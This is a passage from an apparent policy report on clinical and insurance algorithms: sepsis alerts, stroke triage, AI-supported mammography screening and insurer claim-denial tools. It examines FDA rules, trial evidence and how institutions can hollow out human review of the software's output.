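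Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a different type of algorithm that hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version was better than the first at every site and on every measure. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, up from 7 to 14 percent.

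The new version still produces many false alarms. When the researchers counted individual scores instead of patients, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis starting in the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could easily get far too many alerts or too few.

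*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found an even bigger gap between the two ways of counting. The researchers ran the untuned second version silently at three hospitals near Boston, so the scores could not influence care. There were six false alerts for every true one when they judged the model by each patient's highest score, and 24 when they judged it by every score. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, using a local setting that leaves the model's code unchanged. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

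As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version of the model, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, switching to the second version changed only which model triggered the alerts, and the rest of the workflow stayed the same. Replacing a cleared device's algorithm like this would very likely have required a new 510(k).

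### A measured benefit and two authorizations

Some of the best evidence that a sepsis alert can help patients comes from a study of COMPOSER, a model that the University of California San Diego runs in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the alert went live in December 2022 with 1,152 from the five months after. The study estimated that 11.4 percent of the later group would have died in hospital without the alert. The actual share was 9.5 percent, a relative reduction of 17 percent, or 22 more survivors.

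This is encouraging, but the study was not randomized and had no comparison group from the same months. Mortality was 10.3 percent before the alert and fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The rest of the estimated 1.9-point benefit comes from a statistical forecast that mortality would have risen without the alert. The forecast may be right, since the alert's first months ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. However, mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the researchers did not measure whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

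In April 2024, the FDA authorized its first sepsis prediction device, Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route. The device is for patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. It puts the patient in one of four risk categories and, according to Fierce Biotech's *Prenosis nabs de novo nod for AI-powered sepsis risk tool*, does not send alerts. The De Novo route is for devices with no legally marketed equivalent, so the decision suggests that the FDA had not authorized Epic's model, by then six years old, as a device of this kind.

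On April 30, 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a second product, from Bayesian Health, by comparing it with ImmunoScore. Doctors use ImmunoScore to help assess patients they already suspect have sepsis. The new device monitors every adult patient in the hospital and can put a "Sepsis Risk High" flag in the record of a patient no one suspected. The FDA still accepted that the two have the same intended use, so software can take over much of the initiative from doctors without its intended use changing.

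In a study of 7,732 encounters, Bayesian's device flagged 185 of 233 patients with sepsis, or 79.4 percent, within 24 hours of onset. It missed the company's goal, which was for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80 percent, but the FDA cleared it based on its overall performance. Of the device's 1,895 flags, 11.7 percent were correct, which shows that FDA review does not guarantee few false alarms. These results are not directly comparable with those for Epic's model, partly because a flag could count as correct even if it came after sepsis had begun.

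CIDRAP cites stronger results for the underlying system from a 2022 study of more than 764,000 encounters at five hospitals. Patients with sepsis were 18 percent less likely to die in the hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. That study was not randomized either, and clinicians may respond differently to patients who are easier to save.

Manufacturers of authorized software have duties that makers of exempt software do not. In the order for ImmunoScore, the FDA required clinical testing on representative patients and a plan for monitoring performance after sale. It also named overreliance by users as a risk of this type of device, but addressed that risk only through usability testing, labeling and display design. It assigned monitoring after sale to the other three risks it listed, which concern wrong results, poor generalization and bad input data, so a manufacturer must check whether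 its flags are still accurate but not whether nurses and doctors still question them.

### From an alert to a protocol

What happens after an alert depends mostly on the hospital. In the mildest version, the alert is a note in the patient's record. An emergency physician told Scientific American that he liked Bayesian's system because staff who open the record see that the patient is at risk, along with a list of reasons, and then make the decision themselves.

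San Diego's alert requires more of the nurse. It appears when she opens the patient's chart, shows the model's main reasons and offers three responses: no infection suspected, treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. Nurses chose to notify the doctor a little over half the time. They closed only about 6 percent of alerts without answering, perhaps because each nurse received fewer than two a month. The nurse can reject the alert on her own authority, and the doctor decides separately on treatment.

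At Duke University Hospital, nurses monitored a system called Sepsis Watch on iPads. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that they were supposed to call an emergency doctor immediately about any patient flagged as high risk, and that they ran into problems when they did. Under this protocol, the nurse no longer decided whether to call a doctor, but the doctor still decided what to do. The system identified about seven high-risk patients a day during its pilot, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

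Other hospitals require nurses to act on the alerts. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, got a sepsis alert for a patient with leukemia. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that she was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the leukemia into account. Hospital rules still required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection and a higher bill.

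In a case in the AI Incident Database, a charge nurse, who supervises the other nurses on a shift, responded to an alert by telling nurse Adam Hart to give a patient intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear so much fluid and that it might fill her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and insisted. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

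These two nurses' accounts show how a hospital can have a qualified person beside the patient, with better information than the software, and give that person little power to act on it. Two accounts are too few to establish how common such pressure is. Scientific American reports that nurses in California and New York City have also demonstrated in the past two years against unregulated algorithms in hospitals that remain understaffed.

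An alert stops being decision support when staff need permission *not* to act on it. A pop-up that a nurse can dismiss is still advice. A mandatory call to a doctor bypasses the nurse's judgment but leads only to a conversation. A mandatory blood draw affects the patient's body before anyone has agreed it is necessary, and fluids or antibiotics can do serious harm.

Effective autonomy therefore depends on which action is counted. Suppose a hospital's software flags 100 patients in a month. Nurses draw blood from 90 of them because the protocol requires it, and get a doctor's permission to skip the other ten. A doctor then examines all 100 before prescribing anything. Effective autonomy is 90 percent for blood draws and zero for antibiotics. If the hospital later lets nurses start antibiotics under the same protocol, the second figure could also rise to 90 percent without any change to the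 software.

### Whether anyone has to tell the FDA

A hospital that writes its own protocol for responding to the flag almost certainly does not have to file anything, because the filing rule for cleared devices does not apply to hospitals that only use the product. Bayesian states in its labeling that the flag "should not be used as the sole basis" for determining whether a patient has sepsis. A hospital could argue that a mandatory blood test respects this warning, since the test provides another basis. Automatic antibiotics would be harder to defend, but the hospital would still not have to file anything.

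If the software is exempt, there is no authorized version to compare the new use with. One of the FDA's examples of enforcement discretion is a program that recommends a single path for each patient with chronic back pain, such as referral to a surgeon. The FDA expects a clinician to review the recommendation and act on it. But a clinic could set its scheduling system to book the surgeon as soon as the recommendation appears. The program's maker would not have changed the product or its purpose, and may never find out about the automatic booking.

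If a vendor built the same automation into its own product, however, the product would become a device subject to FDA oversight, because software meant to replace or direct a clinician's judgment fails the third criterion. The vendor would probably need authorization before selling it. In practice, the distinction is hard to draw. The FDA treats a set of standard orders "for an HCP [health care professional] to choose from" as compatible with the exemption. If the vendor ships the orders as a menu and the hospital preselects them all, the clinician has to opt out of treatment instead of choosing it, yet neither the vendor nor the hospital has clearly gone beyond what the exemption allows.

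It is less clear how the rules apply to hospitals that build their own models. The registration exemption for hospitals that use someone else's device does not cover a university that wrote the software itself. San Diego's team set its own thresholds for retraining COMPOSER and called this a predetermined change control plan, the FDA's term. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later addition, a language model that weighs other possible diagnoses when COMPOSER's score is uncertain. A company would very likely have to file with the FDA to make such an addition to a cleared device, unless an authorized plan covered it.

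### Arguments over the exemption

There are good reasons for the exemption. Most of the software in the FDA's examples does routine things, such as warning about drug interactions, giving reminders about vaccinations and flagging duplicate tests. A doctor can check such a warning in a minute, and the information behind it has to be current. If a company had to file with the FDA whenever a drug's labeling changed, patients would be less safe. Review can also take many months. The FDA received the application for ImmunoScore in May 2023 and granted it almost 11 months later. If a tool really does save 22 lives in five months at two emergency departments, many patients could die because of a delay that long.

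Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that the FDA had narrowed the exemption beyond what Congress wrote. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that they included the current chairman of the Senate health committee and that they blamed the extra conditions for holding back innovation. In BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the regulatory attorney Brad Thompson criticized the rule on time-critical decisions in particular, saying it had no basis in the statute. He had a point about the third criterion, which mentions neither urgency nor the number of options. In 2026 the FDA moved the rule to the fourth criterion, where it is easier to defend because a clinician who has no time to review a recommendation cannot review it independently.

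Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals before outsiders showed how poorly it worked. Critics of the exemption usually cite it first, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the FDA has considered sepsis alerts to be devices since at least 2022, so a narrower exemption would not have affected Epic's model. The exemption's more basic weakness is that each company decides for itself whether its product is exempt and does not have to tell anyone. A register of the products for which companies claim the exemption, with their reasons, would at least let the FDA see what it is not reviewing, and would cost much less than reviewing all of them.

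As a safeguard, Congress allowed the government to bring exempt software back under device rules if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government must first give notice and allow time for comment. It also needs evidence of harm, which the makers of exempt software have little reason to collect.

The other serious objection is that the exemption relies on a clinician's freedom to disagree, and a hospital can take that freedom away. FDA review would not fix this. If Beebe's alert had come from a cleared device, the device's labeling would have warned against relying on the alert alone, but her hospital could still have required her to draw the blood.

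## Imaging software used beyond its original role: stroke triage and breast screening

Hospitals can also use imaging software for more than its labeling covers. In 2022 the FDA warned that clinicians might be using stroke software to diagnose blocked arteries, although the agency had authorized it only to flag urgent scans. In breast screening, software helps radiologists find cancer, but a Swedish trial and a Danish program used its scores to decide which scans would get one human reader instead of two. A randomized trial eventually supported the breast-screening change, but nobody ran one for the stroke software's new role before clinicians adopted it.

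### Triage, detection and diagnosis software

FDA rules divide software that looks for disease in images by the kind of result it produces. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians, lists four types in its comments on the exemption petition that the FDA later refused. The last column of the table below comes from earlier research that Yuba and Iwasaki cite.

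| Type | What it does | Usual test before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Flags whole exams that someone should look at sooner | Software alone |
| Detection | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Reader study |
| Diagnosis | Assesses how suspicious a lesion is | Reader study |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks areas and assesses them | Reader study |

In the reader study for an early version of Transpara, the breast-screening software in the Swedish trial, 14 radiologists read 240 images. Their AUC was 0.86 without the software and 0.88 with it. The maker of HALO, a stroke triage tool, ran it on 364 images without any clinicians, and it detected 91.1 percent of the blockages.

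The lighter test for triage software is reasonable only because a radiologist is supposed to read every scan. If a stroke team assumes that no alert means clear arteries, a blockage that the software missed becomes far more dangerous.

The company chooses which type of device to apply for, and the same algorithm can end up as different types in different countries. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (Hillis, Visser and colleagues, 2024) describes a chest X-ray algorithm from Lunit as an example. The European version covers ten findings and shows where each one is on a heat map. The American version is a triage device that covers two findings and shows only which exams are positive. A triage device's modest role may therefore reflect the company's choice of clearance more than any limit of the algorithm.

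### Alerts for blocked brain arteries

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. Quick treatment can limit the damage, but a specialist first has to learn of the blockage. In February 2018 the FDA authorized ContaCT, now called Viz LVO, to speed up that step. Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a copy of the FDA's record, describes the software as a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool." It analyzes a scan and alerts a specialist while the radiologist reads the scan in the usual way.

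The company compared its software with two neuroradiologists and, according to the FDA, showed in a clinical study that the software could notify a specialist sooner. The authorization created the triage device type. Hillis and colleagues report that 30 more devices had 510(k) clearance under the same product code by July 2022.

The labeling for Viz LVO, which Innolitics also reproduces, makes the notified clinician responsible for viewing the full-quality images on a diagnostic viewer before making care decisions. It warns against relying on the software to make or confirm a diagnosis. These instructions are hard to enforce in an emergency, because the product is useful when its alert arrives before the radiologist's report. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance might come from teams trying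 to do the right thing for a patient under time pressure.

### The FDA's 2022 letter

The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, a letter sent to health care providers on April 11, 2022, reports that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know the software was only for triage. The letter is good evidence that the FDA was worried, but it does not name a product or hospital, describe an incident, or estimate how many clinicians were misusing the software, so it cannot show how common the misuse was.

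The FDA feared that clinicians would base a diagnosis on the software, or trust it for arteries that its maker had never tested. Either could delay or prevent a correct diagnosis and lead to injury or death. The agency had five recommendations for providers:

- Never use the software in place of an imaging physician's interpretation.
- Do not treat an unflagged scan as proof that there is no blockage.
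- Use the software to prioritize suspected cases, which can improve workflow.
- Make sure that an imaging physician still reads the unflagged scans.
- Find out which arteries the product covers, from the labeling or the manufacturer.

None of this was new or binding. The FDA did not order a recall, ask manufacturers for new submissions or require hospitals to check how their staff were using the alerts. It encouraged providers to report injuries, and the existing reporting rules for manufacturers and hospitals still applied. The agency also said it was working with manufacturers to inform providers and studying how imaging AI performs in practice. BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software* noted that clinicians remained free to use the products outside their labeling.

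The FDA could at least have asked for data on how often specialists act before anyone has formally read the scan. Hospitals usually record when a radiologist signs a report and when treatment starts, and the software can record when it sends an alert, so a hospital could work this out by comparing the times. It would be harder to find the patients who went untreated because the software sent no alert.

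In July 2023 the FDA added a new study to the letter but left its recommendations unchanged. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst, 2023) tested two triage products on consecutive emergency stroke scans, one product at each of two hospitals. It treated the original radiology reports as the correct answers.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
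|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no result from the software | 79 | 20 |
| Sensitivity the manufacturer reported | 97% | 87.8% |
| Measured sensitivity, main arteries at the front of the brain | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Including the next branches of the middle cerebral artery | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Including all the large arteries near the base of the brain | 59.9% | 59.4% |

For blockages in the main arteries, Hospital B's product did slightly better than its manufacturer had reported. Both products did much worse on other arteries, where a team that relied on the software could miss treatable strokes. Across all arteries, each product missed about four in ten blockages. Some of those misses may have been in arteries the software was never designed to check, but a specialist waiting for an alert may not know which arteries it covers.

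The software also gave no result for about one scan in nine at hospital A, and a busy team could easily mistake a missing result for a normal one. False alarms are less of a problem because they prompt a specialist to look at the images. The study measured only the software, not whether clinicians at either hospital relied on it too much.

Vague labeling may contribute to the problem. The American College of Radiology complains that statements of intended use have sometimes failed to distinguish physicians trained to read images from other staff with access to the software. It links this partly to products sold for use across a whole hospital system. ContaCT's stated users, "hospital networks and trained clinicians," include many people who would not normally interpret a brain scan alone.

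### One reader instead of two

In many European breast-screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. An older meta-analysis found that adding the second reader helps detect about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. But most women screened do not have cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Software that could identify low-risk scans would let a program reserve its second readers for the remaining scans.

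The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden compared standard double reading with reading supported by Transpara, software that gives each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. Women at four screening sites could opt out, but only 0.2 percent did. A computer randomly assigned each woman's scan to one of the two methods. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on exams with scores of 8 or higher. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start but first looked at the images without the marks. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

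Removing a reader could have led to missed cancers, so the researchers planned a safety check for when 80,000 women had enrolled. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in the existing program. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported the results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* in 2023. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, and the AI group required 44.3 percent fewer readings. The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

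ScreenPoint Medical (2025), which makes Transpara, reports a 29 percent increase in cancer detection for the full trial. More detection is not necessarily better, because some cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue never become dangerous. In the safety check, the AI group had 60 cancers of this kind, compared with 38 in the control group.

A better test is how many cancers the screening missed. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no more screenings are due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. Among the 105,915 women followed, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

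The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20 percent more interval cancers with AI. The measured rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The top of that interval was just under the limit, so the AI procedure passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. An 18 percent increase would mean only about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

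Radiologists could have become careless with low-scoring exams. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed them the scores, on the theory that this would reduce unnecessary recalls of low-risk women and missed cancers in high-risk women. The team took the unchanged rate of false positives as a sign that the software had not caused harmful automation bias, but that rate showed only that the software was not leading radiologists to make more unnecessary recalls. The final results are more reassuring about missed cancers, because interval cancers would probably have risen if radiologists had been dismissing real cancers on the basis of low scores.

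As with the sepsis alerts, the software's autonomy depends on which decisions one counts. A radiologist read every exam, and the software did not clear anyone of cancer by itself. But it determined how many radiologists would read each exam, and in the safety analysis it sent 92 percent of exams in the AI group to a single reader without anyone approving that assignment. The radiologist could still refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues, so the software's assignment was not always final.

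### Denmark's routine program

On November 18, 2021, the Capital Region of Denmark began using one reader for mammograms that its AI system scored as likely normal. The MASAI trial had been enrolling women for only seven months, and its interval-cancer results were more than four years away. The region had evidence from retrospective studies, in which researchers had applied AI to old mammograms, but no results from a randomized trial of reading with AI.

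*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compares women aged 50 to 69 screened in roughly the year before the change with those screened in the 11 months after it. About 70 percent of the later exams had a single reader, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. The table shows the Danish results alongside those from MASAI's safety analysis.

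| | MASAI, double reading | MASAI, with AI | Denmark, before AI | Denmark, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40,024 | 39,996 | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.0% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Reduction in readings | n/a | 44.3% | n/a | 33.5% |

In the Danish study, recalls fell while detection rose, which looks even better than the Swedish results, but the two groups of women were not equivalent. The median time since the last screening was 845 days before the change and 993 days after it, so cancers in the second group had nearly five more months to develop. This may explain some of the rise in detection, but probably not all of it, because the share of small cancers also rose and a longer wait should have produced larger ones. The study followed women for as little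 as 180 days, which is too short to count interval cancers properly.

At first, the region sent exams with scores up to 5 to a single reader. On May 3, 2022, it raised the limit to 7, so more women had only one reader. Screening programs set such limits themselves and can raise them without a new version of the software. The Danish limit was still more cautious than the Swedish one, which allowed a single reader for scores up to 9.

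### What the certificates covered

The letter about stroke software concerned use outside its labeling. It is harder to say whether the breast-screening programs also used software outside its labeling, because Transpara's European and American authorizations differ.

In Europe, medical devices need a CE mark, which shows that they meet EU requirements. ScreenPoint Medical quotes its certification as allowing Transpara to serve as decision support, as an independent second reader or as a tool to optimize workflow. Where two radiologists normally read each exam, users may choose it as a "(partial) replacement of the second reader." This wording covers what MASAI did. The company says it earned this approval "several years ago" but does not say when the wording took effect, so it is unclear whether the certificate already covered the practice when MASAI began in April 2021.

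The certificate also appears to allow AI a larger role than it had in MASAI. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes a Stockholm study in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists as an independent reader of screening mammograms. AI and one radiologist performed about as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives overall.

The American clearance is narrower. In the text reproduced by Innolitics, version 1.7.0 (the one used in MASAI) is indicated as a "concurrent reading aid" for physicians. The FDA cleared version 2.1.0 for the same purpose in November 2024, with a warning that it is "not intended to replace a physicians' own review of a mammogram." Yet the clearance summary lets users decide how to use Transpara in the reading process. An American clinic with two readers could argue that it may drop one for low-scoring exams, since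 a physician would still review every mammogram. But the clinic would still be replacing the second physician's review, which the warning seems to rule out.

The question seldom arises in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram. To cut reading workload as Sweden did, an American clinic would have to remove its only reader, which MASAI did not test.

The term "second reader" can also cause confusion. In the FDA guidance that Yuba and Iwasaki describe, it means software whose results the physician checks after first looking at the images alone, so the physician still does all the reading. In ScreenPoint's European wording, a second reader can be software that takes the place of a person.

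### Scans that no radiologist reads

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, has gone further and tested a strategy in which the AI software Transpara clears exams it rates low risk without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) gives results for 31,301 women. Under this strategy, radiologists would have read 36 percent of the exams. Cancer detection would have risen from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate from 4.8 to 5.5 percent.

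These are the company's figures. The strategy ran alongside standard double reading of the same exams, so no woman depended on the software alone and its effective autonomy was still zero. ScreenPoint notes that neither its FDA clearance nor its current CE certificate covers clearing exams without a human reader. A screening program that adopted the strategy with today's product would exceed the certificate in a way that MASAI would not under its current wording.

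In MASAI's safety analysis, radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 exams they read. Many doctors would consider that a poor use of scarce radiologists' time. The result gives some idea of how many cancers a program might miss if it dropped the reader for this group. The program would have to decide whether six missed cancers among 30,000 women was acceptable, and what to tell the women about who had checked their scans.

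The reader can also consider symptoms that women report, which software that analyzes only the images cannot. Of the 440 women whom radiologists recalled after a single reading, 114 had reported a symptom, such as a lump. If software replaced the reader, the program would need someone else to follow up on these reports.

### Whether a good trial can replace a review

There is a strong argument that MASAI made another regulatory review unnecessary, because a regulator would struggle to ask for better evidence. The trial randomized more than 100,000 women, had a rule for stopping if detection fell too far, and measured the cancers that screening missed. By comparison, the reader study for that early version of Transpara could not show what happened to patients afterwards.

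Regulatory approval also doesn't guarantee that such evidence exists. Lång and colleagues searched the literature up to the end of 2020 and found no prospective trials of AI in mammography screening. If Transpara was already certified to replace a second reader before 2023, the certifying body accepted that role without a randomized trial. For European programs, MASAI may have been a much more demanding test than certification.

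But MASAI's results support only the use it tested. The trial used one version of the software, one make of mammography machine and the radiologists of a single reading center in Malmö, most of whom had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. Other programs will differ in some of these respects, and each can set its own limit for single reading. ScreenPoint estimates that Transpara is now used as a second reader or for triage in about 65 percent of Danish screening programs and 40 percent of Swedish regions, and for a third of Spain's screening population.

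The software has changed too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 2.1 has a different algorithm design and more training data than version 1.7. For the American clearance, ScreenPoint tested the new version by itself on 10,207 exams, 1,350 of them with cancer, to show that it was equivalent to version 1.7.2. The new version can also compare a woman's current exam with her earlier ones.

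The MASAI researchers anticipated this problem. They plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can run updated algorithms on them and compare the results with what happened to the women. This is a sensible and fairly inexpensive way to check whether a new version would have given a low score to a woman who turned out to have cancer, but it cannot show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores. Lång and colleagues also warned that good results could encourage over-reliance on AI and, over time, increase harmful automation bias, which the trial cannot detect because it stopped enrolling women in December 2022.

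Trial results also do not bind the screening programs that use the software. Even if MASAI had found many more interval cancers in the AI group, that result alone could not have obliged the Danish region to bring back its second readers. Researchers can only publish their findings, while a regulator can make an authorization depend on a particular limit for single reading or require the manufacturer to report interval cancers.

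A trial like MASAI is therefore best used as evidence in a review. It could make the review much shorter, because the regulator would not have to ask again whether single reading can be safe. The regulator could concentrate on how the new product and program differ from those in the trial, such as a new algorithm, less experienced radiologists or a higher limit for single reading. Leaving scans unread would require new evidence, since a radiologist looked at every scan in MASAI.

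This approach would have been hard to apply to the stroke software. A screening program has to decide to drop its second reader, so it can run a trial first. Stroke teams seem to have come to rely on alerts gradually, over many urgent cases, so someone would have had to notice the change before a trial could begin.

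## When human sign-off stops being a check

Hospitals don't usually measure how carefully a specialist checks a stroke alert, so there are few records of how much stroke teams relied on them. Health insurers keep much better records of their reviewers. Two American insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, have used software in deciding which care to pay for, and both say that doctors make the denials. Leaked documents, a Senate investigation and several lawsuits describe in detail what those doctors and their colleagues did.

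Neither tool was an FDA-authorized device. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news outlet STAT wrote in a 2023 series, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, that the FDA evaluates AI that doctors use to detect disease or choose a treatment, but that tools insurers use to decide whether to pay for the treatment do not get the same scrutiny.

### Cigna's PxDx reviews

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," is Cigna's list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. A computer compares claims with the list, which Cigna says lets it automatically approve those with the correct diagnosis codes. Claims whose codes don't match go to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review them. Former employees told ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum, that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said that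 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Internal spreadsheets support their account. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical record. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain how the reviews worked.

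One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test, which confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated in one company document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

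Cigna says the approvals were automatic, and if the former employees are right, the denials nearly were too. PxDx's effective autonomy would then be close to 100 percent, although it is little more than a lookup table. Cigna (2025) has denied in court that PxDx is even an "algorithm." According to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company also says that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. This limits how many claims the process affects, but it doesn't affect how carefully the doctors read them.

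Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, defended it on grounds of cost. A conventional review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test, so adding the test to the PxDx list replaced automatic payment rather than a careful review. Company officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

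That is a fair description of what changed inside Cigna, but an automatic denial carries a different risk from an automatic payment. A wrong payment costs the insurer a few hundred dollars, while a wrong denial leaves the patient with the bill, and the patient has to know enough to contest it. For this reason, many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds.

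### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict began as a forecasting tool. It compares a patient with a database of six million others, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It then estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving the hospital, and gives a target discharge date. Its maker, naviHealth, manages this kind of care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the federal health program for older Americans. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020.

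At naviHealth, a case manager runs the algorithm, collects the patient's records and decides whether to ask for more days or recommend ending payment. A physician reviewer makes the final decision. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that after the purchase they had less and less freedom to depart from the algorithm's forecast. In 2022, the company set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 percent.

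The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay 101. If one of them developed pneumonia and needed another week, the group would exceed the target by six days unless others left early. Amber Lynch, a case manager whom the company fired in 2023, said she had missed this target and others, as well as paperwork deadlines. Another case manager had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in one recent week, which left little time to argue for keeping any of them longer.

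UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. It says medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. According to naviHealth, the 1 percent target was one of several performance measures, and missing it only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons.

Even if all of this is true, the target could have weakened the physicians' review. A physician reviewer works mostly from the file and recommendation that a case manager prepares. If case managers stop asking for extra days, the physician sees fewer arguments for granting them, and a conscientious doctor could approve nearly every recommendation in good faith. The company could cause this without changing the algorithm, because the pressure on case managers comes from the target in their performance reviews.

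In some cases, insurers stopped paying for care close to the date an algorithm had projected. The algorithm projected 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, a naviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she could not yet dress herself. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative." Dolores Millam, who had UnitedHealthcare coverage and a broken leg, was projected to need 15 days. Her payments ended a couple of days after that, while staff were still moving her with a hoist. She also won, after a bill of almost $40,000. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and providers in several states had also noticed payments ending close to the projected date. Most of these accounts come from people who objected, so they cannot establish how often this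 happened.

The forecasts may also be partly self-fulfilling. Many patients cannot afford to stay once payment stops, so they leave at about the projected time and the forecast looks accurate. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay is not a biological variable, because it depends on things like family help and money. If naviHealth adds these shortened stays to its database, the next patient's forecast will be shorter too.

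### Evidence from denial rates

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines prior authorization, in which a provider needs the insurer's approval before giving care. It draws on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, denied 8.7 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Over the same period, its denial rate for skilled nursing homes rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent, while its rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

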